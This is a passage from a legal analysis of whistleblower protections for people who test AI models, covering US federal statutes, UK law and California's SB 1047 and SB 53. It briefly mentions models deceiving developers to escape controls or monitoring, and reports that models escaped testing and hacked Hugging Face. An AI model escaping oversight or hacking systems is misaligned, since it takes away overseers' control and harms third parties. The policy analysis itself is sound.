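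A whistleblower's protection may also depend on the type of agreement between CAISI and the developer. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements. The statute on these agreements (15 U.S.C. 3710a) prohibits disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the company supplied. The laboratory "may" protect comparable information that the joint research produces, for up to five years, but does not have to. By the reasoning in *MacLean*, that discretion is not a specific prohibition. A developer's internal documents would be riskier to publish than CAISI's own finding that the model failed, although the Trade Secrets Act might still cover the finding if it revealed enough about how the model works.

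The Whistleblower Protection Act's exception for disclosures prohibited by law does not apply to reports to an inspector general. Nor does it apply to reports to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation against federal staff, or to an employee whom the agency's head has designated to receive them. The Act also protects disclosures of unclassified information to Congress. The scientist could therefore give the Commerce Department's inspector general test transcripts that would be dangerous to give a newspaper. If the results were classified, the scientist would need to send them to a recipient approved for classified material, using an approved method.

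The inspector general oversees the Commerce Department's programs but has no general power over AI companies. A report could not stop the release, but it could lead to an inquiry into why CAISI stayed silent, or to a referral to the Justice Department if the developer had lied to the government.

### Agencies' own confidentiality agreements

The Whistleblower Protection Act bars officials from implementing or enforcing a nondisclosure policy, form or agreement unless it states, in prescribed wording, that it does not override employees' rights to communicate with Congress, to report wrongdoing or danger to an inspector general or the Special Counsel, or to use any other whistleblower protection (5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(13)). The same provision bars officials from imposing an agreement that restricts such reports.

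The rule binds officials with authority over personnel. If CAISI disciplined the scientist for breaching CAISI's promise to a developer, the scientist could argue that it was enforcing an unlawful nondisclosure agreement. The rule would not stop the developer from suing over an agreement the scientist had signed with it directly, so CAISI staff have a reason to refuse such agreements.

These provisions became more important in 2026. In September, Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the Trump administration was considering drastically expanding agencies' use of nondisclosure agreements. Democrats from Virginia responded with a bill that would let whistleblowers sue if their agency disciplined them for breaking one. A federal employee normally has to take a retaliation complaint to the Special Counsel and then to the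 Merit Systems Protection Board before going to court. The existing rule would still apply to any new agreements, so they would need the prescribed statement and could not restrict reports to an inspector general. Their main effect might be to leave people unsure whether they can lawfully report, since a scientist who has just signed a broad promise of silence may not trust an exception near the end of the form.

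Government evaluators could lose more protection if their civil-service status changes. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule on Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career jobs that influence policy. The government expected the category to cover about 50,000 positions, and agencies can dismiss people in them without the usual appeals. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes jobs taken out of the competitive service because of their "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". People in the new category therefore cannot take retaliation complaints to the Special Counsel, and the rule leaves agencies to enforce the ban on retaliation themselves.

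The president decides which positions move. A scientist who only runs tests has a good argument that the work is technical. Someone at CAISI who also drafts testing guidelines or advises the department on AI policy is at greater risk of being moved, and could lose the act's outside enforcement without any change in their daily work.

### Contractors and grant recipients

Someone who does the same testing for a government contractor is not a federal employee, so the Whistleblower Protection Act does not apply. A separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees. Congress enacted it as a pilot program in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016. A parallel statute, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers employees of Defense Department and NASA contractors.

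The protection covers reports of gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, gross waste of federal funds, abuse of authority or violations of law related to a federal contract or grant, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The employee can report to a member or committee of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office, a law enforcement agency, a court or grand jury, the federal employee who oversees the contract, or someone at the contractor responsible for addressing misconduct, but reports to the press are not protected.

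An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, compared with 180 days under section 806. If the agency denies relief or takes too long, the employee can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Remedies can include reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs. The statute has a non-waiver clause. Annual spending laws also bar federal contract money from going to companies whose internal confidentiality agreements stop workers from reporting fraud, waste or abuse to federal investigators.

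This statute protects a nonprofit evaluator's staff better than section 806 does, provided that the government funds the evaluator. If CAISI hired the nonprofit in the imaginary case to design biological tests, the researcher would become a federal contractor's employee and would not have to show that the nonprofit was the *developer's* contractor or that the developer was listed on a stock exchange. The researcher could also report to the CAISI official managing the contract, whereas it is doubtful that section 806 covers a report to CAISI. The statute does not protect the researcher if the nonprofit has no federal contract or grant, so staff at an evaluator funded only by private donations have less protection than staff at one with even a modest federal grant.

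The link to public money also affects what the researcher can report. The developer's false statement would have to be a violation of law "related to" a federal contract. That might be true if the developer had used the false result to sell its model to an agency, but probably not if it had only posted the result online. The clause on public danger doesn't mention contracts or grants, so read literally, it would let the researcher report any substantial and specific danger. An employer would reply that the statute is about contracts and grants, so the danger should arise from one.

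The statute gives freelance testers less protection because it covers "an employee", and they work for the developer, not the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Under such contracts, the statute can protect a developer's own employees, but an independent contractor would have to establish employee status or rely on a change in the law.

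### S. 4631 and the vote the House postponed

Congress came close to making that change in 2026. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, S. 4631, would replace "an employee" in both contractor statutes with "a protected individual". Under the text that the Senate passed unanimously on May 21, reproduced in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), this term includes:

- contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees themselves;
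- their current employees, and former employees who made the disclosure before their employment ended;
- people who perform personal services for the government under a contract.

The first item would be the most unusual for evaluators. A nonprofit with a CAISI contract would have rights as an organization, which Gitau and colleagues want the main federal AI bill to provide. If a large contractor dropped the nonprofit as a subcontractor for reporting a danger, the nonprofit could complain in its own name. The bill would offer less protection if a developer with no role in the federal contract cut off the nonprofit's access to its models. It forbids discriminating against a protected individual, but the existing remedies are orders to the contractor or grantee concerned, and the developer would be neither.

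The personal services clause would help an expert whom CAISI hired directly for a few months. Current law mentions personal services contractors, but its wording can be read to protect only those contractors' employees. The developer's freelance tester would gain protection only if they were a subcontractor on federal work.

The bill would also protect people who refuse an order to break a law related to a contract or grant. A tester told to alter a result before sending it to an agency would be protected for refusing, even without having reported anything. Officials would have no authority to ask a contractor to retaliate, and those who did could face discipline. The non-waiver clause would cover "any public or private agreement", and FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that this includes nondisclosure agreements. The nonprofit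 could not use its employee's promise of silence to defeat a claim. Because the nonprofit would itself be a protected individual, the clause could also cover its own promise to another company, although a private developer would surely dispute that reading.

S. 4631 would put public danger in a separate clause from contracts and grants. This supports the literal reading, under which the danger need not come from federal work. Representative Eric Burlison's remarks in the Congressional Record (2026) are some evidence against that reading. Presenting the House version in July, he described the protected subjects as mismanagement, waste, abuse or danger "related to a contract or grant". Courts usually give a statute's wording more weight than a sponsor's summary, so the researcher would still have the better argument.

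Almost nobody publicly opposed the bill. Burlison cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. The House passed its version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on July 20. It kept the existing exemption for intelligence agencies and their contractors, which the Senate version would remove. That difference could matter to AI testing, because some tests of models' cyber and weapons abilities draw on classified knowledge.

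The House took up an amended version of S. 4631 on November 30, under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority, as Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) explained. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026), the chair declared that the ayes had won the voice vote. Representative Glenn Grothman then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the vote. Grothman himself had moved to pass the bill, and such objections are a routine way to get a recorded vote, so the delay is little evidence of opposition. The recorded vote was still pending on December 1. The Senate would have to accept the House's changes before the bill could go to the president.

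### The United Kingdom

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, now part of the Employment Rights Act 1996, applies to both civil servants and private workers, regardless of who pays their employer. A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or the concealment of one of these. The wrongdoer can be anyone, and the wrong can occur outside the UK. A scientist in London could therefore report a Californian developer's false statement without showing that it harmed the British government.

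A worker normally reports to the employer, but the act can also protect a report to another person if the worker reasonably believes that the failure is mainly that person's. An outside tester's email to the developer's head of safety, which section 806 does not clearly protect, could therefore be a protected disclosure in Britain. The worker can also report to a legal adviser or to a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons". The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and no body on the list has a general responsibility for dangerous AI models, so a worker reporting to a regulator would have to fit the problem into an existing field, such as health and safety or data protection.

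Disclosure to the press has stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. Usually the worker must also have tried an official channel or have good reason to fear reprisals or a cover-up. These last requirements do not apply to an "exceptionally serious" failure, which could include a false report about a model's ability to help with biological weapons.

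"Worker" is wider than "employee" and includes people who personally do work for someone else, unless that other party is a client or customer of their own business. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court applied the term to a partner in a law firm. A freelance tester who works mainly for one developer on its terms could qualify, while a consultant with many clients might not. The act also covers many agency workers. In *Day v Health Education England* (2017), which concerned a junior doctor, the Court of Appeal accepted that a worker supplied by one organization to another can claim against both if both substantially determine the terms of the work. That might help an evaluator's employee whom a developer supervises closely.

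Employees of private British evaluators have the same rights, whether they work for a company or a charity. Apollo Research began in London, and a researcher it employs there would be covered. The researcher could bring a claim against the employer, but usually not against the developer.

The act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. The researcher's promise to the evaluator is therefore no longer an obstacle, but the evaluator's promise to the developer still stands. If the developer sued for breach of confidence, the defendant could argue that disclosure served the public interest. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), a close parallel, two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave a newspaper internal documents casting doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed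 publication because faulty readings could lead to wrongful convictions.

Official secrets law is the main limit on protection for government staff, because a disclosure does not qualify for protection if making it is a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it an offense for civil servants and government contractors to disclose certain information without authority, including damaging information about defense or international relations, and it has no public interest defense. The act also covers information whose release is likely to result in a crime, so publishing the transcript of a model's failed weapons test could be an offense even if publishing only the result would not be. A developer's ordinary commercial data is not automatically an official secret. The whistleblower law does not cover intelligence agency staff, which may matter for any who work on the institute's security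 tests.

Officials at the European Commission's AI Office are subject to the EU Staff Regulations, which are separate from the national laws that the office's reporting tool for outsiders depends on. Articles 22a to 22c require officials to report suspected illegal activity that harms the Union's interests, or serious misconduct by EU staff, to a superior or to the EU's anti-fraud office. The articles protect officials who report in good faith. Officials may go to certain other EU institutions if the first recipient doesn't act in time, but the rules offer no comparable protection for going to the press.

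### The government scientist's options

The table applies if the information is unclassified and the scientist reasonably believes that the developer's report is false and that the model is dangerous.

| Recipient | Scientist at CAISI | Scientist at the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Own managers | Protected, if the report meets the *Covington* or danger test | Protected |
| Inspector general or Special Counsel | Same, even if the report includes trade secrets | No direct equivalent |
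| The developer | Probably the same | Protected if the developer is mainly responsible |
| Member of the national legislature | Probably the same | Depends on the subject or on the stricter rules for wider disclosure |
| Journalist | Doubtful if the report reveals company information | Only under strict conditions, and never if it is an official secrets offense |

The American scientist's safest course is to send the full evidence to the inspector general and describe both the false statement and the danger. The British scientist can go first to the developer and then to the institute's managers. A civil servant who thinks the government is asking for conduct that breaches the Civil Service Code can also complain to the independent Civil Service Commission.

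Both statutes restrain the scientist's employer much more than the developer. If a developer complained and the institute demoted the scientist, the scientist would have a claim against the government. If the developer instead stopped sharing models with the institute, neither law would give the scientist or the institute a remedy. The scientist would also have little recourse if the developer later refused to hire them because they were a known whistleblower. The Whistleblower Protection Act binds federal agencies, and in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025) the Court of Appeal held that the British act generally does not protect outside job applicants.

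## California, 2024 to 2025: contractors written in, then taken out

California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and several of the organizations that test their models, and its legislature passed two bills on frontier AI in two years. The first, SB 1047, expressly protected contractors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The second, SB 53, became law a year later. A July 2025 draft of the bill covered freelance testers and evaluators' staff, but legislators deleted both protections shortly before the final vote. Outside testers now rely mainly on an older statute, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, unless courts read SB 53 more broadly than its history suggests.

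### The complaints of 2024

The legislation followed complaints by AI companies' staff. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared. William Saunders, a researcher who had resigned that February, later told a Senate hearing that people who signed the agreements could not disclose that they had signed (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press).

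In June 2024 Saunders and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization. A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, which would violate Rule 21F-17.

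*How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) connects SB 53's protections with these concerns, all of which came from employees and were about promises to an employer. The letter mentioned outside experts only as people who might receive a warning, although an evaluator's staff may also need to give one.

### Two bills that covered outsiders

SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and hire outside auditors. Its whistleblower section defined "employee" to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors involved in assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. It also bound the developer's contractors, so a testing firm could not have silenced its own staff.

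The freelance tester in the imaginary case would clearly have qualified. The nonprofit researcher would have had to show that the nonprofit was a contractor despite its unpaid access agreement, although the mention of unpaid advisors suggests payment was not essential. Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. His reasons did not concern this clause.

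Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began as a short measure on whistleblowers and public computing. In July 2025, his press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced that the bill would also require the largest AI companies to disclose their safety practices. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, reproduces the bill's text. The bill defined an employee as a person who performs services for an employer, including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who worked on catastrophic risk. It also named independent contractors, freelancers, board members and workers supplied by a labor contractor.

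A separate clause dealt with evaluators. It would have covered any organization that provided a large developer with "goods or services" related to catastrophic risk. The developer could not have made or enforced a contract that prevented the organization or its employees from disclosing such a risk, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority or the developer itself.

This clause addressed the confidentiality promises that evaluators make as organizations, which most whistleblower laws ignore. If it had become law, the nonprofit could have told the attorney general that the developer's report was false, even if its access agreement forbade it. But the clause regulated only contracts and did not forbid retaliation against evaluators, so the developer could still have stopped sharing its models. A nonprofit that tests models for the public's benefit might also have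 had to prove that it was providing a service to the developer.

Other parts of the July text would have made evaluators' findings harder to suppress. Developers would have had to describe in their transparency reports any limits they placed on what outside assessors could tell the public or government officials. Amendments agreed with the committee would also have required developers to treat a model's first reaching one of their own danger thresholds as a reportable incident, so the failed biological weapons test could have been reportable before anyone was hurt.

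### The September amendments

A California Legislature analysis written after the July amendments still described protections for "employees and contractors". Winshell found that contractors were removed in amendments made between September 2 and September 5. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on September 11, lists their removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It says that, as a result, third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people who try to provoke a model into harmful behavior) "are not protected".

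The amendments also removed the clause on evaluators' contracts and the requirements to disclose limits on assessors, report danger thresholds and, from 2030, undergo independent audits. A year later, Newsom signed new bills on audits, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

Two technology groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. In a July letter, the California Chamber's coalition warned that people might abuse the whistleblower provisions and harm developers' trade secrets and reputations. It also objected to calling contractors "employees", because this could later cause disputes over their legal status. It suggested "covered person"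 instead, which would include both groups. That change would have met the objection about legal status and kept contractors protected, but legislators removed contractors altogether.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that AI companies had raised concerns about insiders revealing proprietary information. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. Wiener said he could not remember the details of the late changes, and his office declined to name the people and organizations involved. The record therefore shows the general reason for the narrowing, but not who asked to remove contractors or why the evaluator clause was also removed.

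| People covered | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employees | Yes | Yes | Yes, if responsible for the relevant risks |
| Independent contractors | Yes, if working on critical harm | Yes, if working on catastrophic risk | No |
| Evaluators and their staff | Probably, if the evaluator counted as a contractor | Yes, but only against contracts that prevent disclosure | Not expressly |

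### What SB 53 protects

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

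The whistleblower provisions are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", meaning one whose responsibilities include assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their alteration or theft, that causes death, injury or property loss;
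- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behavior.

This list determines who is protected, and a separate provision determines what they can report. A covered employee can report a danger before any harm occurs if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can also report a violation of the act's transparency rules, including its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Winshell confuses the two provisions in arguing that staff generally have no protection until someone has been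 hurt.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes the risk from information publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

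The failed test in the imaginary case fits the first of these categories well. The developer might reply that the model only repeated published science, so a covered employee would want to explain what the model added, such as instructions for a step that the literature leaves out. The false report is easier to match to the statute if the model exceeded the computing threshold, because no one would need to estimate how many people might die. The developer could still argue that its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

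A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from reporting these matters. This is an anti-impediment rule, like the SEC's. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to the public or the press.

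Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether the law refers to California's attorney general or the federal one. The ambiguity probably matters little, because the act gives "the Attorney General" several duties toward the state legislature, including a yearly report on whistleblowing from 2027, and the US attorney general would be a federal authority anyway. CAISI should also count as a federal authority, but a member of Congress is less certain to.

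Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the developer retaliated.

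SB 53 uses the standard of proof that Ganz and Koch recommend, which puts the heavier burden on the developer. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the developer's conduct would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. For an employee facing dismissal shortly before a model's release, temporary relief could be worth more than damages several years later.

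SB 53 also provides for attorney's fees, but it does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. Luskin expects litigation over what a successful employee can recover, but Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that staff can seek damages for any harm suffered. The law does not exclude other remedies, so an employee who reported lawbreaking can also sue under section 1102.5. Unlike section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, SB 53 does not prevent a developer from requiring arbitration.

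### Whose employee is a "covered employee"?

The definition of a covered employee does not specify who the employer must be. On a wide reading, it therefore includes the nonprofit researcher, who is an employee and assesses the risk of the kind of incident that the law describes.

If the researcher counted as a covered employee, SB 53 would forbid contracts that prevent them from disclosing, whether or not they had signed them. If the developer's access agreement obliged the nonprofit to keep its staff silent, that part of the agreement could be illegal. The developer also could not retaliate against the researcher, for example by warning other companies not to hire them.

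SB 53 helps this argument by instructing courts to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes. Greenberg Traurig also offers cautious support, advising developers to consider ensuring that their service providers and contractors adopt compliant practices, which may mean reviewing third-party contracts. But the firm bases this advice on California's broad definitions of "employee" and its rules on joint employers. Those rules fit a tester whom a developer supervises closely better than a researcher who tests a model from the nonprofit's office.

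The narrow reading, under which the law covers only the developer's own employees, has more support, because other parts of SB 53 make little sense if "covered employee" includes outsiders. A developer must notify every covered employee of their rights, and if it does so in writing, it must make sure they acknowledge the notice each year. It would be odd to require this for the staff of every evaluator. Another provision preserves the developer's freedom to discipline or fire a covered employee for unrelated conduct, which assumes that the developer has that power.

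The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Lawson* also suggests that SB 53's ban on a frontier developer retaliating against "a covered employee" refers to the developer's own employees, because the Court read a ban on a contractor discharging "an employee" as referring to the contractor's own. SB 53's place in the Labor Code, which mostly regulates relations between employers and their workers, suggests the same reading.

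The legislative history is the greatest difficulty for the wide reading. The July draft had a separate clause for evaluators' employees, which the legislature removed, and courts are reluctant to restore by interpretation what a legislature has deleted. This weakens the argument that the removal of contractors doesn't affect the nonprofit researcher, who is an employee. The committee's statement about red-teamers and auditors confirms that at least some legislators knew the effect. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) likewise concludes that evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation for making reports or taking part in government investigations.

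A court would probably adopt the narrow reading, but the question is unsettled. A developer can easily avoid the risk by stating in its access agreements that nothing in them prevents an evaluator's staff from reporting to the authorities. An evaluator negotiating such an agreement can cite the ambiguity as a reason to include that statement.

### Section 1102.5 and other people's lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 is California's general whistleblower statute. It protects employees of any employer, including a nonprofit, who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute or of a local, state or federal rule. They can report to a government agency, including law enforcement, or to a superior or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also protects people who testify before a public body or refuse to break the law.

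The wording of section 1102.5 covers reports of lawbreaking by people other than the employer, and California's appeal courts have read it that way. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a supervisor at a recycling company had reported suspected fraud in a program that pays people for returned containers. The Court of Appeal held that the section protects reports of unlawful acts by third parties, such as contractors and fellow employees, reasoning that an employer may have a financial motive to suppress such reports. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S., Inc.* (2015), a dental practice dismissed an employee who had told the police that a colleague might have stolen her wedding ring. The court upheld a verdict in her favor.

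Both cases involved wrongdoing connected with the employee's workplace, not wrongdoing by a separate company that lets the employer test its product. But the courts relied on the statute's wording, which applies equally to a developer's lawbreaking. The motive that the *McVeigh* court described also fits evaluators closely, because a nonprofit that fears losing access to models has a reason to stop its staff from reporting a developer.

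SB 53 made the older statute, section 1102.5, much more useful to evaluators by making a false safety statement a violation of state law. It also expressly preserves the right of employees outside its definition of "covered employee" to report such violations under section 1102.5. The nonprofit researcher can therefore report the false test result to the attorney general and sue the nonprofit if it retaliates. A report to CAISI should also qualify, because CAISI is a government agency.

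Section 1102.5 also applies when reporting the information is part of the employee's job, which resolves the duty speech problem. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the section protects a report to someone who already knew the facts. The nonprofit therefore could not defeat a claim by arguing that its director already knew that the model had failed.

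The statute does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. Suppose the developer has published nothing about the failed test, has followed its own safety rules and is about to release the model anyway. A covered employee could report the danger under SB 53, but the nonprofit researcher would have to identify a law that the developer was breaking.

Trade secrets are another limit. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to adopt rules that prevent protected reports, but it exempts rules that keep trade secrets confidential, and it does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaks that confidentiality. SB 53's ban on silencing covered employees has no such exception. The federal immunity for confidential reports to officials protects the researcher from trade secret liability, but it does not stop the nonprofit from firing them. The researcher would be safer reporting that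 the published result is false than handing over the developer's technical documents, at least until an investigator asks for them.

The penalty for retaliation is also small: the Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 per violation. LawAI contrasts this with the $1 million maximum for breaching SB 53's transparency rules and doubts that the smaller penalty would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. It might deter a small nonprofit. A lawsuit could cost either employer more, and California also lets employees sue for damages if their dismissal violated a fundamental public policy.

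### Reporting an incident as a member of the public

SB 53 created one reporting route that does not depend on employment. The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must provide a way for developers and members of the public to report a critical safety incident. Freelance testers, nonprofit researchers and nonprofits themselves can use it. A report gives the date, a short description of the event, why it qualifies, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

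The public reporting route offers much less than a whistleblower law. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and SB 53 does not protect people who use the public route from retaliation or from being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. State public records law does not require OES to release the reports, so the sender can at least argue that they disclosed the information in confidence, as the federal trade secret immunity requires. OES can forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency.

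The definition of a reportable incident is slightly narrower than the one that determines who is a covered employee, because theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A failed safety test does not qualify, since nothing has gone wrong outside the test, and even a serious escape might not qualify. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). If nobody is killed or injured, such an event is reportable only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold for a catastrophic risk, or if the models deceived their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

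According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), one choice California still has to make as it implements the law is how to sort incident information. OES could help evaluators considerably by reading reports from recognized testing organizations first, but it could not protect their jobs.

The nonprofit researcher can combine the two laws. OES is a government agency, so section 1102.5 protects a report to it about a violation of law, such as the false safety statement. SB 53 itself does not list OES among those to whom covered employees can report.

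### Is the narrow scope justified?

Most published criticism concerns the limits on who can report and what they can report. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and told Winshell that the narrower scope threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said that employees would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk might cause. Luskin makes a similar objection and lists contractors, consultants and external auditors among the qualified people the law leaves out.

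LawAI's assessment is more mixed. It credits SB 53 with letting covered employees report dangers that break no law, which California had not previously allowed, and considers "reasonable cause to believe" a standard that favors whistleblowers. But it notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A cyberattack directed by a human does not qualify either, however large. New York's law, by comparison, protects some reports of a significant danger to even one person.

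Part of Rosenberg's criticism is too strong. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a risk of more than 50 deaths, not proof that they would occur. That standard may not be hard to meet when a model gives expert help with a biological weapon. But when a failure is new and nobody has measured its consequences, the numbers could well discourage someone from reporting it.

The main argument for the narrow scope is that it should produce better-informed reports, but this is a poor reason to leave out evaluators. LawAI explains that people responsible for critical safety incidents are usually best placed to judge the risks. A salesperson who overhears an alarming remark might misunderstand it, and investigators have limited time. An evaluator's staff, however, may understand a dangerous test result better than most of the developer's own employees. A law could have limited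 protection to people responsible for assessing these risks without requiring them to work for the developer.

Gandhi's concern about trade secrets applies to evaluators, who learn a great deal about unreleased models. But SB 53 protects reports only to officials and people inside the organization, not to competitors or newspapers, and public records law does not require the state to release the reports it receives. The Chamber's worry about employment status is not a reason to exclude an evaluator's staff, because they are already someone's employees.

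A better argument is that outside testing is mostly voluntary, so if the state forbade developers to impose strict confidentiality on evaluators, some might share less with them or stop working with them. The July clause would have limited this problem by overriding confidentiality only for reports to a few recipients about catastrophic risk or breaches of the act. The clause never took effect, so it is unknown whether developers would have reduced access anyway.

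### The nonprofit researcher and the freelance tester

The nonprofit researcher should tell the attorney general about the false statement, not only the danger. Section 1102.5 would then protect the researcher's job at the nonprofit. The attorney general also runs a whistleblower hotline and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review of a call.

An email to the developer's head of safety is riskier, because that person has no authority over the researcher and is not a fellow employee. The July draft would have barred the developer from using a contract to prevent such an email. Current law protects the researcher if they tell the nonprofit's director, who can then contact the developer.

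If the developer punishes the researcher directly, or sues the nonprofit for breaching the access agreement, section 1102.5 does not help, because it applies only to employers and people acting on their behalf. The researcher would have to rely on the wide reading of SB 53. Even on that reading, SB 53 protects a "covered employee", so the nonprofit would have no clear right to sue over its own loss of access.

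A freelance tester's protection depends on whether they really are an independent contractor. Under section 2775 of the Labor Code, a person who provides labor or services for pay is an employee unless the hiring company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade of the same kind as that work. A frontier developer could find the second condition difficult to prove, because testing its models for danger looks like part of its usual business, especially since SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. A tester found to be an employee would have the full protection of both SB 53 and section 1102.5.

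Removing contractors from SB 53 therefore excluded fewer people than it might appear to. However, the Labor Code has exceptions, including for some dealings between businesses and for some people paid to give feedback on products. A developer might argue that red-teaming is feedback. If an exception applied, the court would use an older test that looks mainly at how much the company controls the work. LawAI thinks that someone who works full time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. A virologist hired for one week who sets their own methods and has other clients would have a weaker case.

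A tester who is truly independent cannot use either statute. The developer could decline to offer more work and enforce the confidentiality agreement as far as other law allows. The tester could still send evidence to the attorney general or OES, and federal law would be the main protection against a trade secret suit.

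## Bills in Congress, 2025 to 2026

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, is the leading AI whistleblower bill in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws since the 1980s, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with the Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, the same day. S. 1792 would protect independent contractors, whom California's legislators removed from SB 53. It contains little more than definitions and a ban on retaliation, and it would not require anyone to test a model or publish the results.

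### What people could report

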